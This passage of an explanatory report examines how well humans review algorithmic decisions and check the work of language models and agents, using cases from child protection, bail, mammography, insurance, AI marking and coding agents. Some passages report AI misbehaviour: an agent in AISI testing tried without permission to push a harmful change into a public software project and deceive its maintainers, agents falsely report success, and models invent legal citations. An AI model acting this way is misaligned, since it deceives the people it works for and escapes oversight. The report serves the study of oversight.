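| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The main finding held, but the accuracy comparison reversed. In the first analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers using it, and in the second it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that these data were not enough to tell whether the tool alone or the workers using it did better. Accuracy here is also judged by later events, such as whether the child entered foster care, and an investigation makes some of those events more likely.

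The workers narrowed the gap while overriding the tool in both directions. In the original data, of all the Black children reported to the agency, they declined to investigate 22.3% whom the tool alone would have investigated, and investigated 15.9% whom it would not have. Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors, who described weighing everything they knew about a family and allowing for the tool's limitations.

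The head of the county's human services department told the Associated Press that the comparison was a "hypothetical scenario" far removed from how the county used the tool. That is true, and the comparison can't show whether the county was right to adopt the tool. But assessing what the reviewers contribute requires considering what the tool would have done without them.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) used reports from 2010 to 2020 to study how the tool affected human decisions. Before the tool was introduced, Black children were 11 percentage points more likely than white children to be investigated. Differences in risk explained little of this gap, which was still 8.8 to 10.5 points among children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Introducing the tool reduced the overall gap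 by 3.3 points and roughly halved the gap in how often children were in foster care within three months.

Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan developed the tool, so they have an interest in the result. An earlier unpublished analysis by the developers found no statistically significant effect on the gap in investigations. Still, the two sets of findings are compatible, since the workers may have been fairer than the tool and the tool may have made them somewhat fairer than before. Rittenhouse and colleagues found the effect was concentrated among high-risk families, for whom an investigation was the default. Some of the effect may therefore come from the default rather than from screeners thinking harder about the score.

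*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) also reports encouraging results, from a randomised experiment at another agency that gave child protection workers access to a risk score in some cases but not others. Access reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children, and Rittenhouse and colleagues report that it also reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. But only 4% of the children involved with that agency were Black, whereas more than half of reports in Allegheny County concerned Black children.

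The figures from 2016 to 2018 describe a tool that Allegheny County replaced in November 2018. The second version no longer uses data on welfare payments or food stamps, and it no longer predicts whether someone will report a child again.

### Which judges improve on an algorithm?

In many American courts, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home before trial, and an algorithm may recommend release or detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies such decisions in one US city, using data that begin in October 2016. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the paper develops statistical methods to deal with this gap, known as the selective labels problem.

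90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done when they overrode it. Most did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to reject. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less prone to overreact to striking events.

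This weakens the case for letting every judge override freely, but it doesn't justify removing judges. A court could review each judge's record and give more discretion to those whose overrides help. That would be hard to do fairly. A judge who seldom overrides would take years to build up a record, and a defendant might reasonably object that her liberty depended on her judge's past statistics.

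Public pressure doesn't seem to produce better overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and the number of defendants who misbehaved before trial changed little.

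A recommendation may also change the personal risk a judge takes in making a decision. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. If a person released on bail commits a crime, the judge can point to the algorithm's advice only if it recommended release. Judges can therefore have good personal reasons to follow a recommendation even when they have full legal authority to override it.

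Overrides can also widen racial gaps. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Albright's earlier finding that Kentucky judges making bail decisions overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The call screeners in Pittsburgh did the opposite, so a finding about overrides in one institution is a poor guide to another.

### The randomised trial in Dane County

The Dane County trial described earlier tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). As Imai and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, the PSA gives separate scores for a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. It uses nine factors, which cover age and criminal history but not race or gender. A set of rules then turns the scores into a recommendation.

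The trial described in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) assigned cases for 30 months between 2017 and 2019. A clerk gave each case the next number in a sequence, and that number determined whether the judge saw the scores. Prosecutors couldn't manipulate the process because they didn't know which number was coming.

Showing judges the PSA had little overall effect on their decisions or on how defendants behaved. Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that it led to more lenient treatment of women and stricter treatment of men with high scores. A later analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judges' decisions. It also found that following the recommendations automatically would generally have been less accurate than leaving the decisions to the judges.

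This result can be reconciled with the study of the 90% of judges, which looked only at cases where judges overrode the algorithm, in another city, whereas the Dane County trial compared whole sets of decisions. The tools and the judges may also have differed in quality. A judge who is better than her tool on average should reject much of its advice, and the Dane County judges often disagreed with the PSA. Their disagreement seems to have protected defendants from a mediocre tool, but the county got little benefit from it.

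*Triage Score* (2026) analyses another randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, and takes into account the affidavits in which police explain their arrests. These affidavits contain details that a judge can read but the PSA's nine factors leave out, so they may help researchers work out when a judge has a good reason to disagree with the PSA.

### Breast screening in Sweden

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the largest trial in this area, a Swedish study of almost 106,000 women. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned each woman to either AI-supported screening or standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

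| | AI-supported | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last row works out at about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other. That difference could be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that the AI-supported method was no worse. Earlier results from the trial showed that the method cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

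These are excellent results for AI-supported screening, but they don't show that radiologists catch the AI's errors. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the AI both decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan and helped them detect cancers. The extra detections could therefore come mostly from the AI pointing out tumours that radiologists would have missed, rather than from radiologists correcting the AI.

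To measure the catch rate, researchers would have to look separately at the cancers that the AI rated as low risk. Suppose there were 20 of these and the single radiologist found eight, a catch rate of 40%. If she had found only four, the catch rate would have halved. But the AI group had roughly 420 cancers in all, given the figures above, so the share detected in that group would have fallen by only about one percentage point. The trial also had no group in which the AI read scans alone, so we can't tell from it how much the radiologists added.

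The equal rate of correct all-clears is a little more informative. Radiologists who accepted every false alarm from the AI would probably have called back more healthy women. They evidently didn't, so they either rejected many of its false alarms or used software that raised few. The results also come from software from 2021 and 2022, and radiologists may not work the same way with a newer system.

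### When review takes a second

Sometimes a qualified person approves each decision but barely looks at it. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system at the American health insurer Cigna that checked whether a test or treatment matched a list of diagnoses for which the company would pay. When there was no match, a Cigna doctor signed the denial, often in a batch. Internal documents showed that doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

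That comes to 100 hours of work. Reading each patient's file for five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said it had created the process to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said that PxDx simply matched codes and was not AI, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care.

Cigna's reply is relevant to how much harm the denials did, though a patient who has already had a test can still end up with the bill. It doesn't show that the doctors exercised any medical judgement. If matching codes needs no judgement, the doctor's signature adds nothing, and if it does, 1.2 seconds is too short. Nobody has published what share of errors these doctors caught, but they could hardly have found an error that was visible only in a file they hadn't opened.

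Poland's profiling of unemployed people, described earlier, had a similar weakness. Employment office staff changed a job seeker's category, which determined what help the person could get, in only 0.58% of cases, according to research by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Staff said they lacked time, feared trouble with their supervisors or believed the computer was objective.

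Polish officials had little reason to think that a short questionnaire could sort job seekers correctly more than 99% of the time, so accuracy alone is unlikely to explain why staff made so few overrides. The staff's explanations also suggest that many wrong categories went unchallenged.

### The trial of AI marking in Britain

Jisc, a non-profit that provides digital services to British universities and colleges, began a year-long trial of AI marking in 2025. By the time Jisc published *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI*, 38 institutions were taking part. According to Jisc's *AI in Marking and Feedback Pilot* (2025), some used the tools on current students' work and others on old submissions. Staff had to oversee the marking and feedback in every case.

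In *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026), Jisc reported two main problems with teachers reviewing AI feedback. The feedback looked so complete that it could sway teachers' opinions, and teachers might only skim the work before clicking "next". Jisc doesn't attribute this to laziness, because the institutions had joined the trial to save time, and a teacher who reviews everything carefully may save none.

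Tom Moule of Jisc told Times Higher Education that more oversight reduces the time that AI marking saves (*AI marking trial ‘not looking to replace humans’*, 2026). He thought AI was "a long way off" from playing a role in marks that count towards a qualification. He later suggested that the main benefit might be richer feedback for the same amount of work.

Several participants got better results by making notes on a student's work before they saw the AI's feedback. The teacher concentrated on the overall quality of the work, and the AI checked it against the marking criteria and wrote up the details. Graide, one of the tools in the trial, instead suggests comments based on what the same teacher wrote about similar answers, so she checks whether it has applied her judgement correctly. This should make some errors easier to spot, but if she misjudged the first few answers, the tool may repeat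 her mistake and she will probably agree with it.

The published findings in Jisc's *Insights from the AI in Marking and Feedback Pilot* (2026) come from group sessions, feedback forms and conversations. They don't include how many wrong marks teachers corrected, so readers can learn from the trial how review can go wrong but not how often it does.

ai@cam's *AI in university assessment* describes a project in which AI marks fell in the same degree band as human marks only 35% to 63% of the time, depending on the university. A teacher reviewing such a tool's marks would often have to disagree with them, which is hard to do from a quick look.

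Careless review may also create legal risk. The body that handles student complaints in England and Wales can't reconsider a matter of academic judgement, such as whether an essay deserved a first. But Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) argues that this limit applies only if an expert actually formed a view. Whether a person or a machine decided the mark is a question of fact, which a student can dispute. A university that can't show that its teachers read the work might therefore have to defend marks that nobody could previously challenge.

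### What the successful reviewers had

Four conditions help explain why review worked better in some places than in others:

| Reviewers | Information besides the machine's output | Time | Authority | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County's call screeners | The call and the county's records | Enough to form a view before seeing the score | A supervisor could override any score | Experience of deciding without the tool |
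| Swedish radiologists | The mammogram | Less reading overall, with a second reader for some scans | They decided whom to call back | Specialist training |
| Cigna's doctors | A patient file that they reportedly didn't open | 1.2 seconds | They signed the denials | Medical training |
| Polish employment staff | A meeting with the job seeker | Too little, by their own account | On paper, but some managers discouraged its use | Little training |

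Cigna's doctors had the authority and presumably the skill, but not the time to use either. The Polish staff met the people they were assessing, so they could have learned information the computer didn't have, but many felt unable to act on it. A reviewer may therefore need all four conditions, and an institution that provides only three can still end up with ineffective review.

The bail judges show that even this may not be enough. They had more authority than any reviewer in the table and some relevant information that the algorithm lacked, yet most of them overrode it badly. The best judges apparently used that information better than the others did. So "skill" has to mean skill at this decision, which a court can't infer from a judge's title or years on the bench.

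These comparisons are only suggestive, because the institutions differed in many other ways and no study changed one condition at a time. Still, information independent of the machine's output seems especially important. In the laboratory, people who had only the model's inputs made its forecasts slightly worse. The call screeners, by contrast, did well even though, as Rittenhouse and colleagues note, they never learned how their cases turned out.

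De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether screeners who started after August 2016 would do as well, since they had never made these decisions without a score. We can't tell from how staff responded to the software fault, because it occurred when experienced staff were still getting used to the tool. The county could find out by putting wrong scores into practice cases and comparing screeners who had worked without the tool to those who hadn't.

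## Can people check the work of language models and AI agents?

People catch some of the mistakes in long texts and in the work of AI agents but miss many. The tools researchers have built to help them have so far improved speed and confidence more than accuracy. Results also depend heavily on how people encounter the mistakes. In one test, paid testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands that a coding agent appeared to request. In another, small groups of crowdworkers who judged agents' plans one at a time recognised almost 90% of the unsafe ones.

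### From a score to a chain of actions

Most of the reviewers described so far checked a single output, such as a mark or a risk score. Suppose a language model instead writes 300 words of feedback on each of 1,000 essays. A teacher has to check 300,000 words, about the length of three novels, and any sentence can be wrong even if the ones around it are right. She also has no correct version to compare the feedback with, because two good teachers would write different comments.

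Language models' mistakes are also harder to notice. A zero for a full page of work looks odd, but language models can hallucinate (present invented content as fact), and a quotation the student never wrote reads as smoothly as a real one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, cites research in which people took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

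An agent also takes actions. If the teacher tells one to mark the essays and send out the results, it might open the files, find the marking scheme, fill in a spreadsheet and email the students. If it picks last year's scheme, the marks can be wrong even if it does every later step correctly. The teacher never said which scheme to use, so she may not think to check. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, point out that anyone who gives an agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue it. What the agent does can then drift from what the user wanted.

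She can't fully rely on the agent's account either, since agents sometimes report success when a step has failed. While it works, the agent may also keep asking for permission to edit a file or run a command. Mitchell and colleagues note that she has to judge each request while keeping the whole plan in mind and doing her own work.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes the rules of thumb that software developers use to cope with this load. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers have assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save a lot of time but fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a mistake.

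### Does help from a model make people better checkers?

If people can't keep up, a model could help them check. Shi and colleagues tested this on 3,957 items. The tasks included deciding whether an agent's plan was unsafe, whether a model was being deceptive and whether a statement was true. The team collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online. At least three people judged each item, and the most common answer counted as the group's.

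Without help, the groups were right on 62.5% of the items and the model on 65.3%. (The researchers left out tasks that models found easy, so these figures don't show how often models are wrong in general.) They were often right on different items:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

If somebody always picked the right source when at least one was right, accuracy would be 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. People contributed more to this large possible gain than a second model did. Two different models tended to make the same mistakes more often than a model and a group of people did.

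In one form of help, the model offered up to three possible answers, each with a short reason. The researchers hoped that seeing alternatives would help people notice when the model's top answer was wrong. They shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence so that people wouldn't just defer to the top answer.

With this help, people's accuracy on the items the model got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, a loss of 16.1 points. On the items it got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points. The model was right on 65.3% of items and wrong on 34.7%, so the two changes almost cancel out:

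change in accuracy = (0.653 × 7.3) − (0.347 × 16.1) ≈ 4.8 − 5.6 = −0.8 points

Overall accuracy therefore fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%. But with help, the groups corrected about 280 of the model's roughly 1,370 errors, down from about 500 without it.

The second form of help split each task into parts. The model filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy again fell on the items the model got wrong, from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one set of questions about different cultures, the model filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

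The results for agents' plans matter most for oversight. People recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with the first form of help and 84.9% with the second. They got better at recognising safe plans when they had help, so the help may partly have made them more willing to call any plan safe.

Shi and colleagues call these observational comparisons and don't claim that the help caused the changes. Another reason for caution is that the model answers they scored were not the ones people saw on screen. For two sets of factual questions, the model that produced the scored answers could search the web, while the model helping people could not. Some of the decline may therefore come from giving people a weaker assistant. On one small set of questions about bias, accuracy was more than 30 points higher with either form of help.

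The team also tested rules for choosing automatically between the person's answer and the model's, such as taking whichever was more confident. Across 260 combinations of tasks and methods, even the best rule for each combination did 0.3 points worse on average than using the better source alone. So nobody has yet found a reliable way to get close to 78%.

### Checking an agent's finished work

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people check an agent that uses a web browser, in three studies that each had 12 employees of a large technology company. Amershi, one of the team, also led the work on Microsoft's 18 guidelines.

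In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state. Residency affects the price, but the final figure looked plausible either way, and only two participants noticed the assumption.

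It wasn't always clear what counted as an error. One participant asked for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, received five of the six and decided that was probably good enough. Others changed what they wanted once they saw the results.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each design was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A process can seem reasonable and still produce wrong results, as when an agent opens the essays, consults a marking scheme and adds up the points, but uses last year's scheme.

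For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions and linked everything to the relevant screenshots. Participants judged four finished tasks with this display and four with the old one, and half of the agent's answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
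| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught one | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't list the second row, but it follows from their averages. It shows that the small rise in accuracy came entirely from people rejecting fewer right answers. The new display didn't help them catch more errors, and they felt more confident when they missed one.

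The green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's own record, so it showed a tick for any requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met. This is a fair test, because a real product might well have no better source of information.

With only 12 participants, the difference in speed could easily be due to chance, and the difference in confidence was barely statistically significant. Participants could also use the web, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden an advantage of the new display. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

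### Approving an agent's actions one by one

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command. Users of Anthropic's agent approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Like any agreement rate, this figure is weak evidence by itself of how well people check the requests, because most of the commands are probably safe.

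Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it inserted one permission request that showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that the check had let through, so adding human review to the check would have raised the total only slightly, to 943 (89.6%).

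The company published these results to justify replacing most permission requests with the automatic check, which has been the default for many of its customers since August 2026. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to care what a command did. The 89% is hard to interpret because the company gives no false alarm rate for the check in this test. Still, the test was more realistic than most of the earlier experiments in that it had a single error among many harmless requests.

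People seem to pay more attention to an agent's plans. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Horvitz's old argument for asking the user may help explain this, since she knows what she wants done but may not know what a particular command does. (A rejected plan isn't necessarily a caught error, because she may simply have changed her mind.)

A case from July 2026 shows that one attentive person can stop an agent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing agents with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent tried, without permission, to get a harmful change into a public software project and to deceive the people who ran it. A human maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts, rejected the change.

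The maintainer was much better placed to check the agent's work than Anthropic's testers were. Maintainers know their project, treat outsiders' changes with some suspicion and have no interest in helping a stranger's agent finish its task. But it would be unwise to count on this, since AISI concluded that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. Its staff discovered the activity only afterwards, through general security monitoring, because they had no system for watching the agents as they worked.

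### Invented citations

Court filings offer evidence from ordinary work. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with such material. It contained about 712 decisions at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

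Hicks (2026) writes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of these cases involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Her organisation, the Free Law Project, offers a free tool that checks whether a cited case exists. Invented cases are among the easiest mistakes to catch in a long text, so these lawyers could have checked their citations but evidently didn't, or didn't check all of them. Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, observed that the problem persisted despite court orders, formal opinions and training courses on using AI.

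We can't calculate from this count how often people catch invented cases, because nobody records the ones that lawyers remove before filing or that judges fail to notice. Charlotin thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered. The quarterly number also fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, so it is weak evidence that people have become better at checking.

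Other errors need more work to catch. Hicks points out that a lookup can't show whether a real case supports the lawyer's point, so someone has to read the case. She also describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up. Only a lawyer who knows the client's case is likely to notice that.

Scientific papers have the same problem on a larger scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals' publication processes caught only a fraction of them, although anyone can check whether a paper exists.

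### Do today's agents undermine oversight?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies build and deploy agents makes effective oversight harder. Companies measure an agent by how fast and accurately it completes tasks, and leave users to catch its mistakes. The agent shows its work in a form that suits the agent, as a long stream of steps, and users get tired of approving them. Over time, the argument continues, users also lose the skills they need for checking. (The next section covers that claim.)

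The evidence on tiredness and design mostly supports the guidelines. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as they reviewed more requests. In the browser studies, people struggled with the long list of steps, and they caught the smallest share of errors with the flowchart, which focused most on the agent's process.

However, the new display in the third study was designed for the person checking, and it didn't improve the catch rate either. Mitchell and colleagues expect better tools to be necessary but insufficient, because no display can fix an excessive workload or a user's lack of understanding of the task.

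They also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's ratings and judge agents partly by how users respond. Suppose an agent requests 100 dangerous commands and users approve 86 of them. If the developer counts each approval as a success, training will reward the agent for most of its dangerous requests. It may also reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make users check even less. This could happen without anyone intending it. Shi and colleagues similarly worry that feedback from people who repeat a model's errors may reward those errors. But none of these studies followed a model through such training, so the loop is plausible but has not yet been shown in practice.

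One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that users of a search engine evaluate results, whereas users of an agent authorise actions while it is still working through a plan. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The figures on invented citations fit this reply, since Charlotin attributes the improvement mainly to the technology.

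Another objection is that better AI will make human oversight unnecessary. The best evidence for this is the automatic check on dangerous commands, which did far better than people at a job companies had given them. But that result doesn't show that automatic checks can catch other kinds of error. An automatic check can detect a command that deletes a database, but it can't take into account that the family at the aquarium lives in Seattle unless somebody provides that information. Even Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

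These studies can't establish the paper's boldest claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They show that people often check agents badly, but most of the studies lasted about an hour. The closest evidence is the fall from 17% to 5% within a session, which a night's sleep might reverse. A company could test the claim by planting harmless errors in the same users' work for a year and seeing whether the people who delegate most become worse at catching them.

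## Why do reviewers miss errors?

Carelessness explains only some of the errors that reviewers miss. When a machine is nearly always right, checking it less is a sensible use of time, and its few mistakes are hard to find. Reviewers also misjudge how informative its answers are, and some lack the skill, time or authority to correct it. But people often distrust machines, so any explanation has to account for that as well.

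### Relying on the machine to raise the alarm

In the 1990s, psychologists who studied pilots divided the errors caused by automation bias into two kinds. A person makes an error of omission when she misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a teacher overlooks a copied essay that a plagiarism checker missed. She makes an error of commission when she follows the machine's wrong advice, as when the teacher fails an honest student because of a false flag.

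She might have overlooked the copied essay even without the tool. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues tested this in *Automation* by comparing people with and without an automated aid on the same events. They concluded that having the aid, rather than general carelessness, caused the errors of omission. People with the aid did modestly better on events where it worked properly, so an organisation that looked only at average performance could miss the harm.

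Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), attributes missed errors to how people divide their attention. Complacency, or monitoring a machine too little, occurs when other tasks compete with the monitoring. A teacher who has to check automated marks and write feedback will concentrate on the feedback, because any given mark is almost certainly right. This saves her time, but she can miss the marks that are wrong.

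A 2013 plane crash in San Francisco is an extreme example of relying too much on automation. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues describe how the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 relied on an automatic system to control their speed and didn't realise they had set it up wrongly. The plane became too slow to stay in the air.

People may not know afterwards that they failed to check. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots explained their decisions, they tended to "remember" signs they had expected to see but that never appeared. A reviewer could therefore honestly describe evidence she never looked at, which makes her written reasons weaker proof of a careful review.

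Seeing a machine fail makes people more alert, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a defect with no outward sign. If the agent had visibly failed on the task just before, they resolved 12 of 24 such defects. If it had done one task correctly in between, they resolved only 1 of 11. The samples are small, so the result is only suggestive. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident, and learning the results of earlier rounds didn't correct this.

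### Why people tire, and why they miss rare things

Watching for something that seldom happens is hard, even for people with nothing else to do. Writing about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. As one possible reason, Young and Stanton suggest in *Attention and automation* that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when their workload is very low, leaving less available when something goes wrong.

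In the classic experiments on tiring, the signal appeared only briefly. A teacher can look at a script for as long as she likes, and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that radiologists can do the same with their images. But people miss rare things even when they can keep looking. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment on this, in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

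When targets are rare, people seem to stop searching sooner, so they may never look at the part of the image that contains the target, as *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* explains. They also seem to want stronger evidence before they report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in how much evidence people required (g = −1.80), but no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from other things. Small studies reported the biggest shifts, so the average probably overstates the effect. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices.

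*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, the researchers inserted 100 mammograms with known diagnoses, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session and missed an average of 12% of the cancers. In that session, all six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

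Clinics and laboratories differ in other ways besides how common cancer is. But radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic, where Evans and colleagues argue we would expect them to try harder because they believe the patients are real.

The effect may be weaker for a teacher than for people in some of the experiments, because teachers seldom get feedback on whether each judgement was right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people got this feedback after each image, because it kept reminding them that targets were rare.

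### What happens as the machine improves

The experiments suggest that a reviewer will catch a smaller share of the errors when a marking machine gets better, even if she is just as skilled and tries just as hard. A simple model shows why. Suppose she gives each mark a doubt score. Right marks have an average score of 0 and wrong marks an average of 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. She overrides any mark whose score is above a threshold, and she wants as few wrong marks as possible at the end. The best threshold is:

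threshold = 1 + ½ × ln(number of right marks ÷ number of wrong marks)

For 1,000 scripts, this gives:

| Wrong marks from the machine | Best threshold | Errors caught | Right marks spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 | 421 (84%) | 79 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 46 (46%) | 16 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1 (10%) | Fewer than 1 |

With ten wrong marks, the teacher's best policy is to let nine of them through. If she used the first threshold, she would catch about eight but spoil more than 150 right marks. Evans and colleagues similarly think that caution about rare events is usually wise but becomes a problem when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. If the school considers a missed error ten times as bad as a spoiled mark, the best threshold falls to about 2.1, and the teacher catches four of the ten errors while spoiling 16 right marks.

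The remaining errors will probably be harder to recognise as well. Developers tend to fix glaring mistakes first, such as a zero for a full page of work, and leave subtle ones, such as credit for a keyword in an answer that makes no sense. If wrong marks had an average doubt score of 1 instead of 2, a reviewer following the best policy would catch almost none of ten errors. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes Bainbridge's similar point that removing the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

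The model shows that a conscientious reviewer can have a low catch rate, although real teachers don't calculate thresholds and reading an essay is different from searching an X-ray.

### Anchors and evidence counted twice

A number can influence people even when they know it is meaningless. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. A machine's mark is much more persuasive than a random number, because it is usually close to the truth. Its influence may partly explain why the Greek teachers discussed earlier moved a wrong 5 only part of the way to the fair mark.

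Even a reviewer who consciously considers the machine's answer can give it the wrong weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's estimate and the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. They judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

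The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw its estimates moved their own towards them but became no more accurate on average. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's estimates improved the radiologists' judgements when it was confident that a disease was absent and made them worse when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes that together fit this pattern. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own. Suppose a radiologist starts with no opinion either way, sees a shadow on the X-ray and puts the chance of disease at 70%. The AI, looking at the same X-ray, also estimates 70%. If these were independent pieces of evidence, she could multiply the odds:

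(7 ÷ 3) × (7 ÷ 3) = 49 ÷ 9, or a probability of 84%

But if the AI is responding to the same shadow, its answer adds nothing and she should stay at 70%.

Underweighting matters more when the AI has noticed something she missed. In the model that best fitted the data, radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.88, where someone who combined the evidence correctly would give each a weight of 1:

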